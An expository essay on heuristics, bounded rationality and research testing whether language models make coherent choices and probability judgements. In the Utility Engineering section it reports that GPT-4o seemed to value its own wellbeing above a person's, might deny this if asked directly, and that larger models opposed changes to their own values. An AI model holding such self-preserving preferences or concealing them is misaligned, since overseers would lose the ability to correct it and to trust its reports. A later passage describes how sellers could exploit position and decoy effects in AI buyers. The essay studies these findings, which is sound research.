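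Investment provides an example from outside psychology. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for work on how to calculate the best balance of risk and return, but he divided his own retirement savings equally between the available funds. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared this equal split with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems. The optimising methods used ten years of past returns to choose each month's portfolio. The equal split ranked first on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another, and none of the optimising methods consistently earned more.

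### Bias and variance

Statisticians can explain how ignoring information improves predictions by splitting a method's average squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average prediction across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance measures how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the random variation that no method can predict. AI researchers use a similar split to measure how much a model's mistakes vary between attempts.

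Suppose a commuter wants to predict her waiting time on a new bus route. The true average is 12 minutes and the waits have a standard deviation of 6 minutes, so the noise is 6² = 36. She can use the average of her recorded waits as her prediction, which has no bias and a variance of 36 divided by the number of waits. Or she can always predict 10 minutes, the average for the whole city, which has a bias of 2 minutes but no variance.

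| Waits recorded | Error of her own average | Error of always predicting 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 9 + 36 = 45 | 4 + 0 + 36 = 40 |
| 9 | 0 + 4 + 36 = 40 | 4 + 0 + 36 = 40 |
| 36 | 0 + 1 + 36 = 37 | 4 + 0 + 36 = 40 |

With fewer than nine waits, she does better to ignore her own data. With more than nine, she does better to use it.

The same thing happens when a method is too flexible. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More complicated curves always fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple degree-4 polynomial gave the best predictions for other days. The more complicated curves also fitted chance variation in the sample, which is called overfitting.

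Take-the-best seems to benefit in a similar way. Its rivals estimate how the cues depend on one another, which is difficult with few examples. When the researchers changed take-the-best to account for these dependencies, its accuracy in the city task fell to about the level of its rivals. But they also built an artificial environment in which the changed version did better than the original. In both cases the difference came almost entirely from variance. The formula applies only to squared error, and bias and variance combine differently when answers are either right or wrong.

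These results are consistent with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, which shows that an ideal agent deciding on its own cannot expect to do worse by looking at free information first. The theorem doesn't apply to multiple regression or to a commuter who relies only on her own average, because neither is an ideal agent. An ideal agent would combine her data with what it already believed about bus routes. If average waits on the city's routes vary around 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 2, the best prediction after four waits gives a weight of 4/13 to her own average and 9/13 to the city average. The expected error is then about 38.8, which is lower than with either simple method.

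To do this, she has to know how much the routes vary. If she wrongly thinks the standard deviation is 6 minutes, she will give her own average a weight of 80 per cent, and her expected error will be 41.9. She would do better to predict 10 every time. The contests therefore show that heuristics can beat sophisticated methods that real agents use, but not that they can beat an ideal agent with accurate prior beliefs.

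### Errors or adaptations?

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave heuristics a worse reputation in the 1970s. They agreed that heuristics are often useful, but designed experiments to show how heuristics lead people to violate the laws of logic and probability. In one problem, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was blue, and tests show that he identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. Most people say there is an 80 per cent chance that the cab was blue. But in 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly identify 12 of the 15 blue cabs and mistake 17 of the 85 green ones for blue. He would say "blue" 29 times and be right 12 times, so the chance that the cab was blue is 41 per cent.

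Gigerenzer judges a strategy by its ecological rationality, or how well it suits the environment where the agent uses it. Simon had compared human rationality to a pair of scissors, with the limits of the mind as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. On this view, the same heuristic can be rational in one environment and irrational in another. Take-the-best tends to do well when data are scarce and noisy, and when several cues carry the same information.

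Some of this dispute is about emphasis. Both sides accept that heuristics are biased and that they work in some situations and fail in others, but Kahneman and Tversky mainly studied the failures and Gigerenzer mainly studied the successes. The wording of a problem also affects how many people get it wrong. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, people read about a politically engaged woman called Linda, and many judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When Klaus Fiedler asked which was more frequent instead of which was more probable, the share of people making this mistake fell from 77 to 27 per cent.

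The main substantive disagreement is about what makes a judgement good. Kahneman and Tversky tested whether judgements agree with logic and probability. Gigerenzer thinks that accuracy and speed in real environments matter more than consistency. The two sides also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Kahneman and Tversky attributed many errors to "representativeness", or judging by similarity. In 1996 Gigerenzer argued that psychologists should replace such labels with precise models, while Kahneman and Tversky argued that researchers can measure representativeness in experiments without defining it in advance. Gigerenzer and Brighton later objected that psychologists have used the label to explain both why gamblers expect a run of reds to end and why basketball fans expect a run of successful shots to continue. Gigerenzer's position is stronger, because a procedure such as take-the-best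 makes a definite prediction in each case that a test can contradict.

Each side's evidence is strongest for a different kind of problem. The cab problem is a small world in Savage's sense and supplies all the numbers, so there is nothing to estimate, and ignoring the share of blue cabs does not reduce variance. In the city and investment problems, the agent has to learn from limited data how much each piece of information matters, and ignoring some of it can help.

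Take-the-best also requires more work than its short list of steps suggests, because someone has to learn how valid each cue is and rank the cues. Its supporters think critics exaggerate this effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that ranking cues by validity requires transitivity, so the heuristic relies on some of the consistency that Gigerenzer considers less important.

### Does the ideal remain the standard?

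Philosophers have a similar dispute about belief. Ideal epistemology studies what an agent without cognitive limits should believe. Ralph Wedgwood, for example, imagines an angel inside the thinker's head that knows everything about her state of mind and does any calculation she needs. Bounded epistemology studies how agents should think given their limits.

The main argument for the bounded approach uses the principle that "ought implies can", so people can only be required to do what they are able to do. For example, nobody has a duty to lift a five-ton boulder. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, applies this principle to thinking. An ideal agent never has inconsistent beliefs, but the philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that checking even 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency is impossible in practice. They allow 2¹⁴⁰ (about 1.4 × 10⁴²)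 combinations of true and false, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy estimates that a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them. If rationality requires only what an agent can do, it cannot require this check.

Defenders of the ideal can reply that a standard is different from a requirement. A wrong answer to a sum is still wrong even if the person giving it could not have worked out the right one. Similarly, an agent can fall short of perfect consistency without being at fault. Many defenders add that people should approximate the ideal as well as they can, for instance by checking more of their beliefs.

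The reply justifies keeping the ideal as a standard for judging results, but the advice to approximate it is less convincing. An ideal agent uses all its data, but a commuter who copies only that feature may predict worse than one who ignores her data. Defenders of the ideal also compare it to physicists' frictionless models. The Internet Encyclopedia notes that physicists later add friction back in to make their models more accurate, whereas many philosophers treat the ideal as their final answer.

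Bounded theories must specify which limits count. According to Thorstad, Jennifer Carr and Robert Pasnau complain that such theories depend too much on context, convention or ordinary language. Carr observes that we usually make allowances for a person's limited memory and processing speed, but not for delusional reasoning or an inflated opinion of their own driving. All of these are facts about how human minds work. She argues that there is no principled place to draw the line between them, so whether we judge someone rational depends on which limits we happen to hold fixed.

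Thorstad proposes holding fixed an agent's cognitive architecture, the parts of its mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. This includes the capacity of working memory but not having forgotten a partner's birthday. It also excludes bad heuristics and overconfidence, because the same mind could reason better. Thorstad accepts that the boundary is not perfectly sharp, but points out that we also distinguish culpable from non-culpable ignorance without knowing exactly where the line is.

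This answers Carr's examples fairly well, but one of its justifications is weaker. Thorstad argues that we should hold the architecture fixed because nobody can change it at the moment of choice. But people often can't change an ingrained habit of thought at that moment either, and doing so may take years. For a computer program, what we should hold fixed also depends on whether we are judging the program or its developers. A program may be unable to add memory or change what it has learned in the middle of a decision, but its developers could have done both before releasing it.

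Pasnau has a different ideal, which already allows for human limits. He first describes the most perfect state of knowledge that beings like us could reach, then considers how much of it we can reasonably expect of ordinary people. Thorstad prefers to start with a standard that applies directly to each belief or way of thinking, such as "use the most accurate method available to you". The standard could also be expected utility. The cognitive scientist Andrew Howes and colleagues, for example, call a system rational if it maximises expected utility given its architecture and environment. Like bounded optimality, this approach keeps the ideal agent's measure of success but compares only the methods that the real agent can use.

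## Do language models choose consistently?

Language models choose consistently in some tests but not others. They rarely make circular choices, and they almost always reject an investment with a lower return and a higher risk. But the same models often answer differently when researchers swap the order of two options, add a bad third option, or ask about related events in separate conversations. In most of these experiments, the models make quick choices between imaginary outcomes, which may tell us little about how they behave when doing real work.

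### Early tests with budgets

In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the kind of budget test that economists give to people. The model divided budgets between two goods in four settings: risk, payments at different times, sharing with others, and food. Andrews reports that its average CCEI, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a set of purchases satisfies GARP, was above 0.997 in every setting. People scored lower in comparable experiments.

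The test was fairly easy, though, because it used only two goods and few budgets. With two goods, any violation of GARP shows up as a contradiction between two purchases. With more goods, an agent can also fail through a longer cycle of purchases in which every pair looks consistent. Andrews recommends richer tests. He also proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range prevents the exact ties in cost that let the CCEI equal 1 despite a violation.

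High scores may also depend on the role a model plays. In a 2025 study that Andrews cites, telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist made its purchases much less consistent.

Circular choices were also uncommon in early models. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports tests of ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The models generally satisfied transitivity, and all the exceptions were in versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions.

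### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the much broader claim in *Utility Engineering* that large language models have value systems, which become more coherent as the models get larger. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

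The answers varied, so the researchers fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome is itself random. Outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to some of a model's choices and checked how well they predicted the rest.

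The predictions were better for larger models, which also made fewer circular choices. The largest model produced cycles in less than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples, while an agent that flipped a coin for each pair would produce them in a quarter. When the researchers offered lotteries, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, larger models valued them closer to the average utility of their outcomes. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

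Some of the fitted values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued saving about 10 lives in the United States as much as saving one in Japan. To estimate such rates, they fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a × ln(N) + b for each country, where N is the number of lives saved. If a = 1 for both countries but b is 2.3 lower for the first, saving N people there is worth as much as saving one person in the second when ln(N) = 2.3, so N is about 10. GPT-4o also seemed to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, though it might deny such preferences if asked directly. Larger models were more opposed to outcomes in which their own values would change.

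### Does the fitted utility function mean anything?

The basic result also holds in newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, on choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and never less than 88.9 per cent.

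They then tested whether these preferences affected the models' work. Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated from Chinese to English. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Judges who could not see the promised outcome then compared the two pieces of work.

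Excluding ties, work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since what they wrote won 76.8 per cent of the time when the researchers added an appeal to make an effort. Work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against work with no sponsor, so the promised outcome could affect quality in some cases. However, the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. The main finding suggests that a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highly, but the models may also not have treated the sponsor's promise as real.

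Another way to test a fitted utility function is to use it on slightly different outcomes. Suppose a model prefers a law protecting a forest to a new museum. If the protection makes the law attractive, the model should also prefer a stronger version of the law to the museum. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 "ladders", each consisting of one of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, three weaker versions and three stronger ones. The researchers compared every version with each of 30 fixed alternatives 20 times, and counted how often the model's probability of choosing the ladder outcome rose or stayed the same at each step up the ladder.

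On average, 59.5 per cent of these sequences passed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1 per cent when it reasoned before answering. The smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25.3 per cent without reasoning. The models chose the better of two versions on the same ladder 97.3 per cent of the time. The failures appeared when they compared each version with something else.

These numbers look worse than they are, because one small dip anywhere in a sequence makes it fail. If the probability had an independent 8 per cent chance of falling at each of the six steps, only about 0.92⁶, or 61 per cent, of sequences would pass. A model can also pass if its choices don't respond to the differences at all, because a flat sequence never falls. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little as the outcomes improved. The experiment therefore measures fine distinctions, whereas a fitted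 utility function can predict most choices correctly if the model gets the large differences right. Ajayi and colleagues found that position on the ladder did help to predict held-out choices.

Still, their results weaken the claim that larger models are more coherent. The medium-sized GPT-5.4 mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, both with reasoning (74.3 against 58.6 per cent) and without (54.1 against 41.3). Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 sizes but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. The models were less consistent about religion and personal freedom than about protecting life and species. The strongest models tested now have successors, which may behave differently.

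### The effect of forcing a choice

All these experiments require the model to pick one option, even if it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that some models answer "A" whichever outcome comes first. For example, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. The researchers concluded that always answering "A" is a way of expressing indifference. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict a model's choices better.

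This explanation fits the example well, but the practical problem remains. Someone who asks once sees a definite "A" and cannot tell that reversing the order would have changed the answer.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models two more possible answers, "equal preference" and "depends". They first asked about pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, 48 to 100 per cent of the answers were neutral. They also gave the models detailed moral dilemmas and compared the ranking of values implied by the models' choices with the ranking from the abstract questions.

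Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions made the two rankings more similar for many models. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation between them rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that forced choices had mixed strong preferences with arbitrary ones. But when the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. This may partly reflect a lack of data, since the models often made few definite choices.

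Neutral answers do not necessarily violate the axiom of completeness. "Equal preference" is indifference, which the axiom allows. "Depends" may be a sensible answer to a question that leaves out important details. An agent that still answered "depends" after learning everything relevant would have incomplete preferences, but the experiment cannot show whether the models would still answer that way.

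Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that the context in which people deploy a model also changes its measured preferences and values. Mazeika and colleagues found similar rankings when they translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, changed the labels or put the questions among pages of computer code, but Trhlik and colleagues object that checks of this kind cover only incidental changes to the wording. Utilities fitted in one context may therefore fail to describe the model in others.

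Language models also make inconsistent judgements on behalf of other people. Some systems ask a model to read a person's description of what they want and estimate how much more one item is worth to them than another. If the model estimates that a flat with a balcony is worth 100 dollars a month more to someone than a flat with a garden, and that the flat with a garden is worth 50 dollars more than a flat with neither, then it should value the balcony flat at 150 dollars more than the flat with neither. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes a test of whether a single dollar value for each item can explain a model's judgements. As the title indicates, it often cannot. Even consistent estimates might be wrong about what the person wants.

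### Choosing between investments

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return is likely to vary. In one example, portfolio A has an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and portfolio B has 12 per cent and 20 per cent. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", and the model had to complete the sentence with a single letter.

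A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every token it could write next, then picks one at random by the softmax rule, with the scores in place of utilities. Raising a setting called the temperature makes the choice more random. At a temperature of 1, if token A's score is 1 higher than token B's, the odds of choosing A over B are e to 1, so the model picks A about 73 per cent of the time when it picks one of the two.

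Economists have used the same rule since the 1970s to describe people whose choices vary. In their version, each option has a fixed utility plus a random amount from a particular distribution, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that the two descriptions are mathematically identical. Economists have to infer a person's utilities from many choices, but researchers can read a language model's scores directly if its developer has published the model. They did this for seven models and mostly relied on repeated choices for the other five, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

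This equivalence does not by itself show that a model has preferences. It holds for every token a model writes, including "Paris" after "The capital of France is", where nobody would call the score a utility. Within a single prompt, the scores also cannot rank the options in a cycle, so evidence for a preference has to come from consistent scores across many different prompts. Buchanan and Foster tested for this consistency.

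The study used 170 portfolios, with returns from 2 to 18 per cent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 per cent. All twelve models passed the test of monotonicity perfectly, always favouring a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk. They also passed a test of continuity, in which a gradually improving portfolio should at some point become exactly as attractive as a fixed one. The table gives the other main results. In every column except the last, 1 is a perfect score.

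| Model | Identical options treated equally | Transitivity | Unaffected by a bad third option | Risk aversion (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
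| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

In the first column, both letters stood for the same portfolio, so a consistent model should choose each half the time. A model that chose one letter 99 per cent of the time would score 0.02. Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite all scored 0.000, so they almost always chose the same letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no harm when the portfolios are identical, because the investor gets the same thing either way. It can matter when two different portfolios are nearly equally good. For the other tests, the researchers presented each menu in both orders and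 removed the effect of position. The high transitivity scores therefore apply to a model's corrected choices, while someone who asks only once gets an uncorrected choice.

The third score measures the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added. The axiom of independence is a separate condition, about lotteries. Here the third portfolio had a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. If adding it multiplies or divides the odds by a factor f, the score is 2/(1+f). GPT-4o's score of 0.301 corresponds to a factor of about 5.6, which would turn a 50–50 choice into roughly 85–15. A new option can give a limited agent a good reason to change its mind, as the second café did for the diner, but a clearly worse portfolio does not, because the model already has all the relevant numbers.

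To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ has the utility:

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

Every model had a positive β, meaning that its choices were risk-averse. The differences between models were large enough to affect which portfolio an investor would get. Suppose portfolio A has a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 15, and B has a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 35. Qwen 3 (8B) has a β of 0.003, which makes A worth about 5.2 and B about 7.9. Ministral 3 has a β of 0.011, which makes A worth about 3.1 and B about −3.1. Given how strongly each model responded to utility, and after correcting for position, Qwen would choose B about 70 per cent of the time and Ministral would choose A about 65 per cent of the time.

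The researchers also showed that a developer can change this attitude to risk. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B) further until the difference between its scores for A and B matched the difference implied by a chosen β. With a target of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, the trained model had a β of 0.000087 on new menus. With a target of 0.0045, it had a β of 0.00456. Both versions also treated identical options almost equally, with scores above 0.98. The score for responses to a bad third option rose to 0.948 in the first version but fell to 0.800 in the second.

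The main limitation is that none of the models could reason before answering. Buchanan and Foster compare a one-token answer to a person's quick, intuitive choice, and leave open whether the same preferences persist when a model deliberates. They also studied only one kind of decision, and people's attitudes to risk vary between investments, insurance and other areas of life.

### Probability judgements

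An agent also needs coherent probabilities to fit the ideal. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models from that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on ten rules of probability. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Another concerns conditional probabilities. If a candidate has a 50 per cent chance of being nominated and a 40 per cent chance of winning the election if nominated, the chance of both must be 20 per cent.

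They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee from it in a simulated market. An error of a given size allows a larger profit when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite allow a profit of about 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 allow about 0.06, although both pairs miss the correct total of 1 by 0.1. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. This link was very strong for some rules, including the one on conditional probabilities, and weak for others.

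Making the forecasts more consistent did not make them more accurate, however. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked a model several related questions and adjusted its answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. The adjusted forecasts followed the rules the program had used more closely, but did no better on other rules. Consistency may therefore be a sign of a good forecaster but not the cause of its accuracy. Andrews reports that Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths also found systematic incoherence in the probability judgements of several families of models in 2024.

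In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran a more complete test on 15 models. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed share and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, measured in standard deviations. They then asked for the probability that the return would fall within each combination of ranges, which made 14 questions. They asked each question in a new conversation so the model could not see its other answers, then calculated the best Dutch book against all 14 answers together.

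In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. It should then have given 0.7833 to a return between −1 and 1, but it gave 0.8167. Suppose a ticket pays 1 euro if the return falls in a given range, and its price is the model's probability for that range. A trader could buy tickets on the two smaller ranges for a total of 78.33 cents and sell one on the combined range for 81.67 cents. The payouts would cancel out whatever the return, so the trader would keep 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents for each of the 3 euros at stake across the three tickets.

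The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per euro for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, nearly 100 times as much. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores (the average squared errors of their probabilities) all between 0.197 and 0.216. Here too, the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

The amount of incoherence depended heavily on the questions. It increased when the test included questions about two shares jointly or questions that linked several days. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced it, but naming the company, showing a news headline or giving instructions on how to forecast increased it. Irrelevant details could increase it about tenfold. Random variation also contributes, because a model may give slightly different answers to the same question. The test therefore measures the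 consistency of the answers users receive, but does not show whether the model has a single coherent underlying forecast.

### Can someone profit from the inconsistencies?

In 2025 Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed that a trader can construct Dutch books from language models' probabilities and money pumps from their circular preferences. They also proposed correcting a model's answers before anyone acts on them. The classical arguments therefore apply to language models, but a trader can make this profit only if the model actually trades. Andrews and Sarkar likewise note that their own figures measure incoherence, not returns that an investor could earn. When a model only gives advice, the money at risk belongs to the person who follows it.

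Position and menu effects are probably easier to exploit than circular preferences, which were rare in Buchanan and Foster's tests. These effects are more common, and a seller can use them without finding a cycle. Suppose a program buys insurance for its owner by comparing offers on a website. If it tends to pick the first of two similar offers, the website's operator can put the more profitable one first. The operator can also add a third offer that nobody should want, if they have learned that this makes the program more likely to choose the profitable one. Each owner loses only the difference between two similar policies, but the operator can do this to every customer who uses the same model.

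The owner can protect against the first trick by having the program compare the offers in both orders and look more closely when the answers differ. This doubles the number of questions, but the extra computation is usually small. The second trick is harder to prevent, because the program would have to identify the irrelevant offers and remove them before choosing.

### What passing a test would prove

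If a model passed all these tests, its choices would fit some utility function and its forecasts would fit some set of probabilities. Andrews emphasises that the utility function and the probabilities could still be terrible. Making a model with bad aims more coherent could even do harm, because the model would pursue those aims more reliably.

Coherence is still useful because it makes behaviour easier to predict. Ajayi and colleagues argue that we can trust an agent only if its values are both reasonable and coherent. If the values are reasonable in each case we have checked but do not fit together, we cannot tell what the agent will do in a new case.

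Andrews proposes using the tests in training as well as in evaluation. A developer could give a model many invented choices, measure how incoherent its answers are, and train it to make them more coherent, without anyone having to label the correct answers. Passing the tests would not guarantee coherent answers to new questions, though, and Paleka and colleagues' experience shows that an improvement on some questions may not carry over to others. Andrews suggests including several wordings of each problem and testing consistency within one role at a time, since it is unclear whether a model playing two different people should give the same answers for both.

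A model could also have coherent probabilities and coherent preferences but fail to combine them. For example, it might put the chance of rain at 90 per cent, always prefer staying dry to getting wet, and still advise someone to leave their umbrella at home. In 2015 Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact conditions under which a limited set of investment choices fits a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. Andrews found no study that had tested whether language models' choices meet these conditions.

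Yamin, Tang and colleagues use a related method in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then work out how bad each kind of error would have to be for that decision to be the best one. Suppose a model recommends treating a patient to whom it assigns a 20 per cent chance of having a disease. If it is minimising expected loss, it must weight missing the disease at least four times as heavily as treating a healthy person, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If it then advises against treating a similar patient with a 40 per cent chance, it must weight missing the disease at most one and a half times as heavily, so no single weighting fits both decisions. Andrews reports that in earlier work by Yamin and colleagues, models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their choices, so a doctor who agrees with a model's probabilities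 cannot assume that its recommendation follows from them.

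## Do AI systems behave like boundedly rational agents?

AI systems have limited memory, time and computing power, so they are bounded. It is less clear whether they behave like the boundedly rational agents of economics and psychology, who make predictable mistakes but use their limited resources fairly well. Current language models share a few human biases, lack some and show the opposite of others. They also often use far more computation than easy questions need.

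### Axioms, gambles and prices

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four axioms of rational choice on mostly small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

- **Completeness.** They offered pairs such as 100 dollars today or 105 dollars tomorrow, in both orders. A model failed if it would not compare the options or if its choice depended on the order.
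- **Transitivity.** They compared three options in pairs and looked for circular choices. One set of options was telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent and letting the person die, and telling the truth and letting the person die.
- **Continuity.** They offered 20 dollars for certain or a lottery between 30 and 10 dollars, and raised the chance of winning 30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5. A consistent model should switch to the lottery once and never switch back.
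- **Independence.** They checked whether a model that preferred 30 dollars to 20 still did so when it had only a 67 per cent chance of getting either, and would otherwise get 10.

Models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. However, the prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise the model's money. Any model that follows instructions and can calculate an average should pass these two tests, whatever it would otherwise prefer. The completeness and transitivity tests often did not specify a goal, so they are better evidence about preferences.

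The researchers set no goal in their later experiments, which focused on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. A typical problem offered the model a choice between 50 dollars and a 40 per cent chance of 131 dollars, which is worth 52.40 on average. When Qwen3 reasoned first, it usually gambled if the average was higher than the sure amount and refused if it was lower. When models answered immediately, their choices often depended very little on the difference between the two amounts. With reasoning, Qwen3 also gave stated probabilities roughly their true weight, unlike people as prospect theory describes them. It showed little loss aversion, accepting an even chance of winning or losing once the possible gain was about as large as the possible loss. By Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 estimate, a typical person would want a possible gain of about 22.50 dollars before risking 10 on such a gamble.

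Some other results were further from the ideal. When offered a prize for drawing a red ball, most models nearly always chose an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls over one with an unknown mixture. Psychologists call this ambiguity aversion, and it is usually much weaker in people. This choice alone does not violate the axioms, because it is consistent with expecting fewer red balls in the second urn. To show an inconsistency, the researchers would also have to offer the prize for a black ball, and the model would have to choose the first urn again.

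The models' prices are harder to defend. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it, which economists call the endowment effect. Every model in the study did the opposite. On average, Qwen3-4B would sell an everyday item such as a mug or an umbrella for $5.17 but pay $7.89 to buy it. If it traded at these prices, someone could buy an item from it, sell it back and gain $2.72 each time.

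Tak and colleagues wondered whether the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted, so they told it instead that the item was a gift and that someone had asked to buy it. The model's average selling price was still only $4.13. They suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to name a fair or generous price instead of one that serves their own interests.

The researchers also tried to induce emotions in two ways. When the prompt told Qwen3 to act like a frightened person, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When they instead added a pattern associated with fear to the model's internal activations, it became more cautious but still responded to the size of the prize. Fear makes people more cautious too. The prompting result mainly shows that the model can play a role, since it often writes in its reasoning that the user wants it to act afraid. Even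 so, a few emotional words in a prompt can change the model's attitude to risk, which is a practical problem. Both methods also made the models slightly less consistent with the axioms.

### Biases in judgement

Reasoning seems to help less with the many everyday decisions that, unlike lotteries, do not come with all the numbers needed to evaluate them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 short management problems, each in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger one of six biases. To test anchoring, for example, a question about how much of a budget to allocate might first ask whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. Irrelevant numbers like this one pulled every model's answers towards them, by an average of 16 per cent of the answer scale.

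Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that clearly ran in the same direction as in people. Describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses shifted answers by about a third of the scale, but in the opposite direction from people's. A model like this is still sensitive to wording, and an auditor who looked only for the human pattern would miss this sensitivity. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and the tendency to keep investing in a failing project were also reversed in every model, but with only five problems for each bias, these three results may depend on the particular problems.

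Models that reasoned first were no less biased than similar models that answered directly, and their bias did not reliably shrink as they wrote more. The reasoning was fairly short, averaging 437 to 620 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 1,300 to 1,600 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and much longer reasoning might have a different effect. Asking models to restate the numbers in the question reduced anchoring on all five problems, but by only 1.5 per cent of the scale.

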